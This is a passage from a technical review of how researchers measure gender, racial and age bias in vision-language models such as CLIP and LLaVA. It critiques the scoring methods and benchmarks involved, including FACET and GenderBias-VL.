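Image search systems can use CLIP's similarity scores to return the pictures closest to a phrase the user types. Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, tested such searches for 33 healthcare roles. They searched FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced across seven racial groups, with prompts such as "Photo of a dentist", and recorded the perceived gender, race and age of the top 100 faces. They used two CLIP models from OpenAI and two from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. The table gives averages over the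 four models for six of the roles.

| Role | Men | Largest racial group | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4.3% | Latino, 23.8% | 10.0% |
| Midwife | 5.8% | Black, 38.8% | 18.5% |
| Speech therapist | 20.5% | White, 29.8% | 34.8% |
| Surgeon | 67.8% | Indian, 32.5% | 16.0% |
| Psychiatrist | 85.5% | White, 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Ambulance driver | 91.0% | Indian, 30.8% | 12.0% |

The audit has no text-only control and no neutral prompt such as "Photo of a person", so it cannot fully separate associations with a job from a general tendency to return certain faces. In one OpenCLIP model, Indian faces were the largest group for 28 of the 33 roles, which suggests such a tendency. But averaged over the four models, Indian faces made up a larger share of the results for the 14 types of physician (28.8%) than for the other 19 roles (19.4%). If all seven groups were equally common, the share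 would be 14.3%. The gap of about nine points between physicians and the other roles is better evidence of an occupational association than the high share for surgeons alone.

For some roles, gender results were similar across all four models. Men made up 1% to 10% of the results for nurses and 88% to 95% for ambulance drivers. For dermatologists, the share of men was 81% in one OpenCLIP model and 13% in the other. Those two models returned 63% and 39% men across all roles, so this overall difference explains only part of the gap for dermatologists. Racial associations were even less stable. For three roles, including occupational therapist, the leading racial group was different in each of the four models.

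Siddiqui and colleagues treat an equal split among three age groups (under 20, 20 to 49, and 50 or over) as unbiased. Hardly any surgeons are under 20, so a large deviation from an equal split is not in itself evidence of a stereotype.

Search results also exaggerate small differences in similarity because they include only the closest faces. Suppose a collection has equally many women's and men's faces, and each group's similarity to "nurse" is normally distributed. If women's faces are on average half a standard deviation closer to "nurse" than men's, women make up 60% of the closest half of the faces but 85% of the closest thousandth. A 95% share of women among the top 100 therefore does not mean that CLIP places nearly every woman closer to "nurse" than nearly every man.

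In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) examined how closely association scores agree with search results. They tested two versions of CLIP, as well as BLIP-2, which also maps images and text into a shared space. Their tests covered six groups defined by race and gender and, like the tests on 131 models, concerned pleasantness rather than occupations.

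In one of their experiments, they took 1,000 images of Black women's faces and measured how much closer each face was to the 25 most pleasant words in a list than to the 25 least pleasant. They then retrieved the 500 closest words for each face, out of about 20,000, and averaged the pleasantness ratings that people had given those words. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the two measures across the 1,000 faces. It is 1 when both put the faces in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average over 114 such analyses was 0.83, and the results varied with the direction of the search:

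| What the score and the search results both measure | Searching text with an image | Searching images with text |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness, for general pictures and words | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Group, for faces and group names | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Pleasantness, for faces or group names | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Group, for general pictures or pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The most relevant correlation for the healthcare audit is the 0.78 in the bottom right, where the model searches for faces using words that do not name a group. Association scores therefore seem to be a good but imperfect guide to whose faces a search returns. The correlation was weaker for some groups. When BLIP-2 searched for pictures using group names, it was 0.51 for Asian men, compared with 0.86 for White women.

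High correlations are unsurprising here because the association score and the search ranking are both computed from similarities between the same images and text. The study did not test whether a text-to-text score predicts which faces a search returns, so it does not show that a text prior causes the results.

### What co-occurrence in the training data explains

Some CLIP models were trained on public data, so researchers can compare the models' biases with that data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned web images. The team first used a detector to find the people, then discarded those who appeared too small to judge, leaving about 200 million.

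The team used three generative VLMs to classify the gender of a sample of three million figures as female, male, mixed or unclear. They selected 100,000 of these, nearly all ones on which the three models agreed, and used them to train a classifier to label the rest. They labelled race and ethnicity similarly, using seven categories. The gender classifier matched the agreed labels on 97.2% of test images. Two people who checked 648 images found no cases in which it had confused men and women, but it sometimes assigned a gender, often from clothing, where they chose "unclear".

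The classifier labelled about 42% of the figures as men and 35% as women. Girrbach and colleagues argue that this explains why CLIP treats men as the default. The imbalance is in the direction their explanation requires, but it is modest. The log-odds of "female" are ln(35/42), or −0.18.

They then took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", many of them occupations. For each word, they found the captions that contained it and kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men. They measured bias in the data as the share of these pictures that showed women, and bias in CLIP as the difference between the word's average similarity to photographs of women and to photographs of men, divided by the standard deviation.

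The two measures agreed closely. Across the words, a linear fit based on the training data accounted for 57% to 71% of the variance in the bias of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, depending on which photographs the team used to test it. Curved fits added only one to three percentage points. The team repeated the comparison with two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on related data, and obtained 63% and 64%. Results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not White.

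These percentages describe how well the data predict differences between words, not how much of the bias would disappear if the data were balanced. If a model doubled every imbalance in its training data, the line would predict 100% of the variance, even though half of the bias would come from the model's amplification. The labels may also inflate the agreement slightly, because VLMs produced them. If those VLMs guessed from signs of an occupation when a person's gender was unclear, their guesses would add the same stereotypes to the data measure.

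The co-occurrence that Girrbach and colleagues counted exists only in the pairing of captions with images. Suppose 100 captions mention a nurse without giving a gender, and 90 of their pictures show women. The word "nurse" appears only in the captions and gender only in the pictures, so shuffling all the pictures in the dataset among the captions would remove this link between "nurse" and women without changing any caption or picture.

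Other links would survive the shuffling. Some captions contain both "nurse" and "she", and some pictures show a woman in a nurse's uniform. In real data, all three kinds of evidence tend to link an occupation to the same gender, so a strong correlation with co-occurrence does not show which of them CLIP used. Counting gendered words in the same captions, without the pictures, would help to show how much the pairing adds.

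Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues also found that the choice of training dataset significantly predicted the strength of the associations in their 131 models, whereas architecture, model size and dataset size did not. However, they pooled all 26 tests, including some that compared flowers with insects, so the result is not specific to social bias.

An experiment by Kuchlous and colleagues separated the effect of words from that of pictures, though in an image generator rather than a VLM. They trained the generator on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in each category. They represented the words with vectors from a model trained only on news text, in which "nurse" was closer to "woman" and "philosopher" to "man". Women made up 59.6% of the nurses, 44.6% of the philosophers and 50.4% of the people in general in the generator's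 usable pictures. The text vectors were the only intended source of gender bias, so this suggests that text can introduce an occupational stereotype even when the training pictures are balanced. The result rests on only 109 pictures of nurses and 130 of philosophers, and the 15-point difference in the share of women is about 2.3 standard errors.

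## LLaVA: similarity between occupation words and group words

LLaVA's language backbone was first trained on text alone, whereas CLIP's text encoder was always trained with images. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes the backbone of the original LLaVA as a language model called Vicuna. The developers first trained the connector, then updated the connector and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. Most of LLaVA's associations with the word "nurse" therefore probably come from text, but this last stage could have changed them.

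In *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis*, Ji, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured these associations in four models, the versions of LLaVA-v1.5 and LLaVA-v1.6 with about 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They gave each model an occupation word and a group word such as "female", without an image, and compared their vectors inside the model. They also tested the models on photographs of people at work. The text scores are similarities, so unlike log-odds they do not measure the probability the model assigns to either group.

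### How the score works

Ji and colleagues call their measure text sensitivity bias (TSB). They take the vector hₙ that represents the occupation, subtract the vector hₛ that represents the group, and measure how far the result has turned away from the original:

TSB = 1 − cos(hₙ, hₙ − hₛ)

They interpret a larger TSB as a stronger bias towards the group. If "nurse" has a higher TSB with "female" than with "male", the model associates nurses more with women.

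The formula is easiest to understand when both vectors have a length of 1. If c is the cosine similarity between them, then:

hₙ · (hₙ − hₛ) = 1 − c

|hₙ − hₛ| = √(2 − 2c)

cos(hₙ, hₙ − hₛ) = (1 − c) / √(2 − 2c) = √((1 − c) / 2)

TSB = 1 − √((1 − c) / 2)

TSB then always rises with c, so it ranks group words in the same order as cosine similarity. The subtraction only changes the scale. Two vectors with a cosine of 0 have a TSB of 0.29, so a TSB of 0 is not neutral.

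The vectors inside a language model usually differ in length, however, and TSB depends on this too. If r is the length of the group vector divided by the length of the occupation vector, the general formula is:

TSB = 1 − (1 − rc) / √(1 + r² − 2rc)

Cosine similarity ignores r, but TSB rises with r even when the angle between the vectors stays the same. These are the scores for a group vector as long as the occupation vector and for one 20% longer:

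| Cosine similarity | TSB, equal lengths | TSB, group vector 20% longer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

At a cosine of 0.3, the extra 20% in vector length has the same effect as raising the cosine to 0.52. A group word with a long vector can therefore score higher than a word that is more similar to the occupation. For example, if "female" has a cosine of 0.35 with an occupation and "male" has a cosine of 0.30 but a vector 20% longer, TSB is 0.43 for "female" and 0.51 for "male", so TSB favors "male" even though "female" is more similar to the occupation.

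Researchers disagree about whether vector length should affect bias scores. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) discusses an argument that length holds important information, and that bias scores should therefore use the inner product, which is the cosine multiplied by both lengths. TSB differs from the inner product too. When two vectors are at right angles, TSB still rises as the group vector gets longer, while the inner product stays at zero.

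The subtraction comes from research on translation between languages inside a model. Xu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *Language Representation Projection*, averaged the vectors of many sentences to get one vector for each language. They subtracted the vector for one language, such as Chinese, from a model's internal state, added the vector for English, and let the model continue. This raised average accuracy on factual questions in languages other than English from 18.0% to 21.7% in one model and from 20.0% to 20.6% in another, which was evidence that the subtraction was useful. Ji and colleagues subtract the vector of a single term, add nothing in its place and do not return the result to the model. They therefore have no similar check that the subtraction removes "female" from "nurse".

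### Gender

In all four models, "nurse", "dancer" and "cheerleader" leaned towards "female", while "boatman", "electrician" and "referee" leaned towards "male". This is evidence of a text prior for gender, because the models received no image.

A difference in length between the vectors for "male" and "female" cannot easily explain this pattern. A longer vector for "male" would move every job towards "male", but nurses would still be closer to "female" than electricians would be. The order of the occupations is therefore more reliable than the point where they switch from leaning towards one gender to leaning towards the other. A job near that point might have switched sides if Ji and colleagues had used "man" and "woman".

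### Age and skin tone

The results for age look very different. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, "young" had the highest TSB for all 12 occupations that Ji and colleagues list, including teacher, electrician and farmer. Farmer had the highest "young" score, 0.530, compared with 0.452 for "middle-aged" and 0.484 for "older". In LLaVA-v1.6-7B, "young" again had the highest score for all 12 listed occupations.

The results for skin tone were even more uniform. In both sizes of LLaVA-v1.5, "dark" scored highest, "light" second and "medium" lowest for all 12 listed occupations. The 7B model's scores were 0.338, 0.312 and 0.297 for "judge" and 0.404, 0.372 and 0.360 for "farmer".

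"Dark" may simply score higher than "light" with almost any word, perhaps because its vector is longer or because it is closer to occupation words in general. This explanation is simpler than the literal reading, in which the model associates judges, farmers, hairdressers and waiters alike with dark skin. Both words also have many meanings unrelated to skin. Whatever the cause, we cannot learn anything about a particular job from a difference that is the same for every job.

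### Correcting for the group word

One way to remove such an offset is to subtract averages. For each score in the table, a researcher subtracts the average for that occupation and the average for that group word, then adds back the average of the whole table:

adjusted score = score − occupation average − group-word average + overall average

The adjusted score is positive when an occupation is closer to a group word than expected from the two averages. The adjustment leaves the part of the similarity that is specific to the occupation, much as removing the general default from a log-odds does.

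The table below applies the correction to three of the 12 rows for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. It illustrates the method and is not an estimate of the model's bias.

| Occupation | Young | Middle-aged | Older | Young, adjusted | Middle-aged, adjusted | Older, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnast | 0.435 | 0.371 | 0.373 | +0.003 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| Farmer | 0.530 | 0.452 | 0.484 | +0.002 | −0.016 | +0.014 |
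| Motorcyclist | 0.445 | 0.406 | 0.380 | −0.005 | +0.017 | −0.012 |

For farmer and "older", the calculation is 0.4844 − 0.4888 − 0.4126 + 0.4307, or +0.014. Before the correction, all three occupations scored highest with "young". After it, farmer leans towards "older" and motorcyclist towards "middle-aged", while gymnast still leans slightly towards "young".

However, the lean for farmer depends on which occupations are in the table. With all 12 rows, farmer's adjusted scores are +0.009 for "young", −0.015 for "middle-aged" and +0.007 for "older". The model appears to link farmers with middle age slightly less than it links the other occupations, but the difference between "young" and "older" is too small to interpret.

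Across the 12 rows, four occupations end up closest to each age word:

- **Young:** gymnast, gardener, dancer and farmer
- **Middle-aged:** teacher, electrician, backpacker and motorcyclist
- **Older:** referee, boatman, fireman and sculptor

The choice of age word alone accounts for 89% of the variation among the three scores within each occupation. For skin tone in the same model, the figure is 98%, and every adjusted score is within 0.005 of zero. These scores may show some association between occupation and age, but they show very little between occupation and skin tone.

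The correction measures each occupation only against the others in the table, so if a model linked every job with youth, the correction would remove that association along with the artefact. It also assumes that a group word adds the same amount to every score, but a longer vector adds 0.10 at a cosine of 0.3 and 0.20 at a cosine of 0.7. It would be better to calculate plain cosine similarities, which do not depend on length, and then subtract the averages. Using several words for each group, as WEAT does, would also reduce the influence of any one word.

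### Tokens and word frequency

Ji and colleagues do not state which layer of the model they used for TSB, or how they combined the token vectors of multi-token words. If they averaged them, the number of tokens could affect the scores. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) explains that all the vectors in a given layer share a large common component, so even unrelated ones often have a cosine above 0.5. Averaging several token vectors keeps this component and cancels some of what is specific to each token, so terms with more tokens have higher cosine similarities with everything.

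TSB can fall when the cosine rises, because averaging also shortens the vector. Suppose the common component and the token-specific part have the same length, and the occupation is a single token. If the group term has two tokens instead of one, its cosine with the occupation rises from 0.50 to 0.58, but its TSB falls from 0.50 to 0.42. "Middle-aged" probably has more tokens than "young" or "older", and it had the lowest TSB for 10 of the 12 occupations in LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The number of tokens might explain this, but the published details are not enough to check.

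Word frequency could cause a further distortion that subtracting averages would not remove. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) trained two older kinds of word embedding on English Wikipedia and scored each word by its average similarity to female words minus its average similarity to male words. Frequent words tended to score as more male. This remained true after the researchers shuffled the words in Wikipedia, which destroyed every real association but kept the frequencies. They suggest that the cause is a difference in frequency between the gendered words, since "he" appeared 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million.

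These embeddings give each word one fixed vector, so the result may not apply to LLaVA. If it did, common job titles such as "teacher" would move towards "male" relative to rare ones such as "boatman". This effect could explain why three jobs leaned female in LLaVA only if all three were much rarer than the three that leaned male, but "nurse", which leaned female, is unlikely to be much rarer than "boatman", which leaned male.

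### The FACET photographs

Ji and colleagues tested the same models on photographs from FACET, a dataset that Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) built at Meta to measure whether computer vision systems work equally well for different groups. It contains 31,702 images showing 49,551 people in 52 categories. Most categories are occupations, but some are activities or roles, such as backpacker and patient.

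Trained annotators in several regions drew a box around each person and recorded how they perceived the person's gender presentation, age group and skin tone. The age groups were under 25, 25 to 65, and over 65. For skin tone, three annotators each selected at least two neighbouring values on a ten-point scale. Annotators could also give a person two categories, for example when someone in scrubs might be a doctor or a nurse.

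The groups in FACET are unequal in size. Annotators perceived 67% of the people as more stereotypically male and 21% as more stereotypically female, and they placed only 5% in the oldest group. They labelled 415 of the electricians as male and seven as female. When Gustafson and colleagues compared how well models classified two groups, they included a category only if each group had at least 50 examples.

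### Accuracy gaps between men and women

Ji and colleagues cropped the photographs so that each showed one person, then asked questions such as "Is there a nurse in the image?" For each occupation, they subtracted the model's accuracy on photographs of women from its accuracy on photographs of men. They list the 12 occupations with the largest gaps for each model. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for five of the six occupations they give as examples of text bias.

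| Occupation | Lean in text | v1.5-7B | v1.5-13B | v1.6-7B | v1.6-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boatman | Male | +20.4 | +33.8 | +21.6 | +31.6 |
| Electrician | Male | +28.7 | +30.1 | +23.6 | – |
| Referee | Male | +12.3 | +5.1 | +22.8 | +17.2 |
| Nurse | Female | −10.0 | −7.2 | −16.2 | −12.4 |
| Dancer | Female | – | −6.3 | −12.3 | −13.8 |

A dash means the occupation's gap was not among the model's 12 largest. The paper prints the gap for dancers in LLaVA-v1.5-13B as −0.6253, but this is probably a misprint for −0.0625, since the list is ordered by size. For cheerleaders, the sixth example, the gaps were −8.5 points in LLaVA-v1.5-7B and −11.2 in LLaVA-v1.6-7B.

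All of these 20 gaps are in the same direction as the text lean, as one would expect if the text prior influenced the answers. The models recognised male electricians more often than female ones, and female nurses more often than male ones. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the six occupations are strongly gendered in society and almost any source of training data would push a model in these directions.

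Some of the gaps are also based on very few people. If Ji and colleagues used all seven female electricians, a different answer about one of them would change the gap by 14 points, and its standard error could be as high as 19 points. The gap for nurses is much more reliable, with a standard error of at most 3.5 points, because FACET has 322 male and 535 female nurses. Of the 12 occupations listed for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, at least five (electrician, machinist, referee, sculptor and astronaut) would not meet Gustafson and colleagues' requirement of 50 examples in each group.

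The photographs are not counterfactual images, so a gap could also arise if, for example, the male electricians were holding tools more often than the female ones.

LLaVA could also have inherited part of its bias from its vision encoder, CLIP. Gustafson and colleagues tested a smaller version of CLIP than the one in LLaVA on the same dataset and had it choose a category for each person. It recognised nurses, dancers and gymnasts more often when they looked female, by 12.9, 21.7 and 8.5 points, and gardeners and waiters more often when they looked male, by 16.4 and 8.3 points. All five categories also appear in Ji and colleagues' lists of the largest gaps for LLaVA, with gaps in the same direction. CLIP does not contain Vicuna, so such gaps can arise without Vicuna's text prior, although captions also helped to shape CLIP.

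### The information-flow fairness score

Ji and colleagues also examined which parts of a picture the models used. In the first of two stages, they ask about the occupation and calculate how much each image patch contributed to the answer. They combine how active a patch's vector is with how sensitive the answer is to that vector, and average the result over a few middle layers. They keep only the patches whose contribution exceeds a threshold.

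In the second stage, they ask the model about the person's gender, first with the whole picture and then with only the patches they kept. If the model can still recognise the gender, those patches contain gender information, and the answer about the occupation may have relied on it. When the model answers "yes" with only those patches, they repeat the question with the opposite gender to check whether it says "yes" to both.

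| Whole picture | Selected patches | Selected patches, opposite gender | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | +1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | First confidence − second confidence |
| Yes | No | – | +1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | −1 |
| No | No | – | Second confidence − first confidence |

A higher score is meant to indicate that the model relied less on the person's gender. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the average score for men was 0.15 lower than for women among nurses and 0.52 higher among electricians. The group with the higher accuracy also had the higher fairness score in all 48 gender comparisons and in every comparison for age and skin tone. Heat maps for individual pictures fit this pattern. The models relied more on clothing, posture and background when assessing a female nurse, and more on the face when assessing a male nurse.

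Differences in fairness score match the accuracy gaps in direction but not in size, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the accuracy gap for boatmen was 20.4 points and the score difference was 0.07. For astronauts, the accuracy gap was only 6.4 points but the score difference was 0.39.

The score also does not show that the model used the gender information. A patch of a nurse's head may include both a face and a surgical cap. If the cap led the model to answer "nurse", the patch would still reveal the person's gender and lower the score. The scoring rules also give +1, the highest possible score, to a model that answers "yes" to both genders. If one group's selected patches caused more of these answers, that group would appear to receive fairer treatment.

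Even a perfect fairness score would not distinguish textual from visual bias, because a nurse's face could affect the answer whether the model links nursing with women in its language backbone or in its vision encoder.

### From text scores to answers about pictures

Ji and colleagues do not test whether TSB correlates with the accuracy gaps or the fairness scores. They present the text results as a complementary explanation of the bias. For gender, the text results show a prior whose direction matches the image results in the examples above, but not that the prior causes them.

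The published results for age and skin tone do not allow even a comparison of directions, because the tables give the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups without naming the groups. For example, LLaVA-v1.5-7B had a 10-point age gap for farmers, but the table does not show whether it recognised younger or older farmers more often.

If the text prior caused the gaps, occupations with a larger spread in their adjusted TSB scores should tend to have larger accuracy gaps. Across the 12 occupations in the age table for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the rank correlation between the two is close to zero (−0.04). This is weak evidence against a link, because the table includes only occupations with large gaps and some of the groups are tiny, such as the two gymnasts and nine teachers in FACET's oldest age group.

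Research on language models gives mixed evidence on whether bias in internal representations is linked to bias in applications. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a comparison across hundreds of trained models that found no reliable correlation between the two. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that much of the early evidence came from older embeddings with one fixed vector per word, and that some later studies, which gave models tasks through prompts, found stronger associations.

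A better test for LLaVA would calculate adjusted cosine similarities for all FACET categories with at least 50 men and 50 women, then compare them with the accuracy gaps. Running the text part on the original Vicuna as well, much as Srinivasan and Bisk compared BERT with VL-BERT, would show how much training on images changed the prior. Testing whether the prior produces the answers would still require intervening inside the model, as *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* does with LLaVA and FACET photographs.

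## GenderBias-VL: changing gender in the image or in the question

*GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, edits each picture so that nearly the same scene shows a man in one version and a woman in the other. This comes closer to a counterfactual comparison than Ji and colleagues' photographs, which were not counterfactual images. Xiao, Liu and colleagues also varied the gender named in the question, which let them compare the effect of a visual cue with the effect of a word. Their preprint covers 15 open models, and the 2025 journal version covers 19.

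### Building the question pairs

Xiao and colleagues began with 248 occupations from US labour statistics. ChatGPT wrote descriptions of a woman and a man in each job, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced 100 pictures for each combination of job and gender. An editing model then changed the person's gender, following an instruction such as "turn her into a male". Automatic filters kept only pairs in which both pictures showed exactly one person and CLIP recognised the intended gender in both.

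GenderBias-VL pairs occupations in which most US workers are men with similar ones in which most are women. It uses CLIP to measure how similar the jobs' names and pictures are, and allows each job at most ten partners. The resulting 486 pairs of jobs, such as chief executive and executive secretary, cover 177 occupations. The benchmark has 34,581 pairs of questions, or about 71 for each pair of jobs.

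Apart from removing explicit content, the filters checked only the number of people and their gender, so an edit could change other things unnoticed. For example, an editing model might add a tie when it turns a woman into a man, and the tie could make "chief executive" more probable. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their image generators may also be biased.

### One pair of jobs in three conditions

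Suppose the first picture shows a female chief executive and the edited version shows a male one. In every condition the model must choose between "chief executive" and "executive secretary", and "chief executive" is always correct.

| Where gender changes | Picture | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Image and question | The woman, then the man | "What is the female's occupation in this image?", then the same with "male's" |
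| Image only | The woman, then the man | "What is the person's occupation in this image?" both times |
| Question only | The same picture both times, with the person greyed out | "female's", then "male's" |

The last condition, which Xiao and colleagues call a test of language bias, is not a text-only baseline, because the office around the greyed-out figure is still visible and reveals a lot about the job. InternLM-XComposer2, one of the most accurate models tested, chose the right occupation 77.8% of the time when the person was visible and 75.8% when the person was greyed out.

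The question-only condition therefore isolates the effect of one gendered word when the model is also given a picture of a workplace. If the workplace makes the job clear, the word cannot change the answer much, even when the text prior is strong. None of the three conditions is a text-only baseline, which would give the model the same question and the same two options without a picture.

The image-only condition does not isolate visual learning either, because a model that recognises a woman in the picture can still apply an association its backbone learned from text. The conditions differ in where the model gets information about gender, which may not be where it learned to connect gender with jobs.

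### The bias score

For each occupation, Xiao and colleagues take the pictures that show it and compare the probability of the correct answer in the male and female versions:

bias(job) = average of [P(job | male version) − P(job | female version)]

They then combine the two jobs in a pair, where M is the job with more men and F the job with more women:

B = ½ × [bias(M) − bias(F)]

In an invented example, a model shown chief executives gives the correct answer a probability of 0.85 for men and 0.65 for women, so the bias for that job is +20 percentage points. For executive secretaries, the probabilities are 0.60 for men and 0.90 for women, a bias of −30 points. B is ½ × (20 + 30), or 25 points. A positive B means that the model links the jobs with gender in the same direction as the labour statistics, and a negative B means the reverse.

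The score compares the same job across genders, so a general preference for the answer "chief executive" largely cancels out, as does a general male default. But the score uses probabilities instead of log-odds, so it understates changes when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

A model's overall bias is the average absolute value of B across all 486 pairs. Stereotypical differences, counter-stereotypical differences and accidental effects of the image edits all raise it.

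### What the 15 models did

Bias averaged 3.09 points across the 15 models and three conditions. The table gives the overall bias in points for six of the models, and their accuracy when gender changed in both the image and the question. The last column shows how much accuracy changed when the two options swapped places.

| Model | Image and question | Image only | Question only | Accuracy | Effect of option order |
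|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 6.96 | 10.46 | 7.36 | 72.3% | 15.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 6.48 | 5.77 | 4.75 | 77.6% | 8.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 6.30 | 7.24 | 5.38 | 77.8% | 9.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 4.10 | 3.23 | 3.41 | 77.5% | 14.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.91 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 59.1% | 81.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.85 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 52.2% | 95.7 |
| Average of all 15 | 3.37 | 3.21 | 2.68 | 64.6% | 53.8 |

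Some job pairs showed far more bias than average. The highest score for InternLM-XComposer2 was 37.3 points, for dentist and dental hygienist. Chief executive and executive secretary scored 34.0. This matches the maximum for mPLUG-Owl2, so the score probably comes from that model alone.

The low bias scores of the two LLaVA-1.5 models do not show that they are fairer. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right almost every time when the correct answer was in one position and about 4% of the time when it was in the other. A model that chooses by position hardly responds to the picture, including the person's gender. This weakens Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that models become more biased as they become more capable, because part of the trend may come from weak models ignoring the picture.

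The effects of changing the image and changing the word also overlap. If they were independent, changing both would have an effect close to the sum of the separate effects, which is 5.9 points on average. Changing both had an average effect of only 3.4 points, and the effect was smaller than the sum in 14 of the 15 models. In InternLM-XComposer2, it was smaller than the effect of changing the image alone.

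One would expect this if the word and the picture both indicate the person's gender and either is enough to trigger the same association. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the question-only condition used altered pictures and the scores ignore the sign of differences, so accidental differences are counted twice in the sum.

Xiao and colleagues also tested two commercial models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, on the ten most biased pairs of jobs. They measured changes in the chosen answer instead of in probability. By this measure, Gemini-Pro was nearly three times as biased as GPT-4o.

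### Comparing picture bias with word bias

Xiao and colleagues averaged each occupation's bias over all the pairs that contained it, to compare the conditions by occupation. Across occupations, the image-only and question-only scores had an average correlation of 0.77. The models' bias and the gender balance of the US workforce had an average correlation of 0.68. Both averages exclude Kosmos-2, which performed worse than random guessing.

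Much of the 0.77 may reflect agreement only on the direction of the bias. Jobs with more men mostly have positive scores and jobs with more women mostly negative ones, so the occupations form two clusters. Suppose the clusters are centred on +3 and −3 points in both conditions, and scores within each cluster vary randomly and independently between conditions, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The correlation would then be 0.78, even though the strength of a job's picture bias within its cluster would not predict the strength of its word bias. Separate correlations for the two groups of occupations would show whether the conditions also agree on the size of the bias.

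The same applies to the correlation with labour statistics, which has exceptions. Most US financial managers are women, but InstructBLIP treated the job as the more masculine one in eight of the ten pairs that included it. The other two pairs compared it with jobs in industry or engineering.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the match between picture bias and word bias to the language backbone. The backbone processes both the picture and the question, so its associations should affect both kinds of bias. As indirect support, they gave the image-only test to the CLIP models that serve as vision encoders in these VLMs. They reasoned that if the picture bias came from the encoder, a VLM and its encoder should be biased on the same pairs of jobs, but the average correlation between their biases was only 0.26.

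That average includes several models whose answers depended mostly on the order of the options. The table lists seven VLMs by their accuracy in the image-only condition.

| Model | Accuracy | Effect of option order | Correlation with its CLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 95.6 | 0.00 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 56.1% | 84.0 | 0.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.9% | 79.3 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 64.0% | 68.9 | 0.21 |
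| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 68.8% | 56.7 | 0.41 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.6% | 13.6 | 0.44 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 78.1% | 8.1 | 0.52 |

More accurate models almost always have higher correlations with their encoders. For this comparison, Xiao and colleagues counted how often a model's chosen answer changed. A model that chooses by position rarely changes its answer, so its scores are mostly noise and cannot correlate strongly with anything. The two models that used the pictures best had correlations of 0.44 and 0.52 with their encoders, so the encoder may well contribute to their bias.

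The figures 0.77 and 0.26 are also not comparable. The first is based on probabilities, averaged for each occupation over up to ten pairs of jobs. The second is based on changes in the final answer for individual pairs, which are much noisier. Most pairs also have a positive score, so the scores don't form two clusters that would raise the correlation.

Xiao and colleagues also report that only 11% of biased questions were the same for InstructBLIP and its encoder. They do not state how much overlap to expect by chance.

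Picture bias and word bias could also match because the backbone and the vision encoder separately learned the same stereotypes from their own training data. The correlation of 0.52 between InternLM-XComposer2's bias and CLIP's could have the same explanation, so it does not prove that InternLM-XComposer2 inherited its bias from CLIP.

A stronger test would keep the vision encoder and connect it to a different language backbone. If the backbone produces both biases, they should change together.

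### PAIRS: scenes with two plausible jobs

Each picture in GenderBias-VL was generated to show one job, so every question has a correct answer. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* used scenes that fit two jobs equally well, such as a person in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse. Its dataset, PAIRS, has 50 scenes, each in four versions that show a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Midjourney generated all 200 pictures, and the researchers checked by eye that the versions were otherwise alike.

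Twenty of the scenes concern occupations. The researchers asked four open models three times per picture to choose between the two jobs. They scored the job with more men as +1, the job with more women as −1, and a refusal or any other answer as 0. All four models had significantly higher average scores for pictures of men than for pictures of women. In a typical case, a man wearing a headset was labeled a system administrator and a woman wearing one was labeled a receptionist.

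PAIRS also covers race, but it tests race against social status and crime instead of occupations. Three of the four models associated white people with higher status, and the difference was significant in two. The question closest to occupation, "boss or employee?", gave small and mixed differences. When the models had to choose between a criminal and an innocent explanation of a scene, their choices did not differ significantly by race. But in stories about the same pictures, all four models used words related to crime for a Black man in an orange prison jumpsuit, and none did for a white woman in the same jumpsuit.

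The occupation test shows that changing the person's appearance changes the model's answer. It doesn't remove the picture or change the gender in the question, so it cannot separate the effects of text and vision. The study doesn't determine how much of the bias comes from the language model, the vision encoder or the training that combined them.

### ModSCAN: two faces, or no face at all

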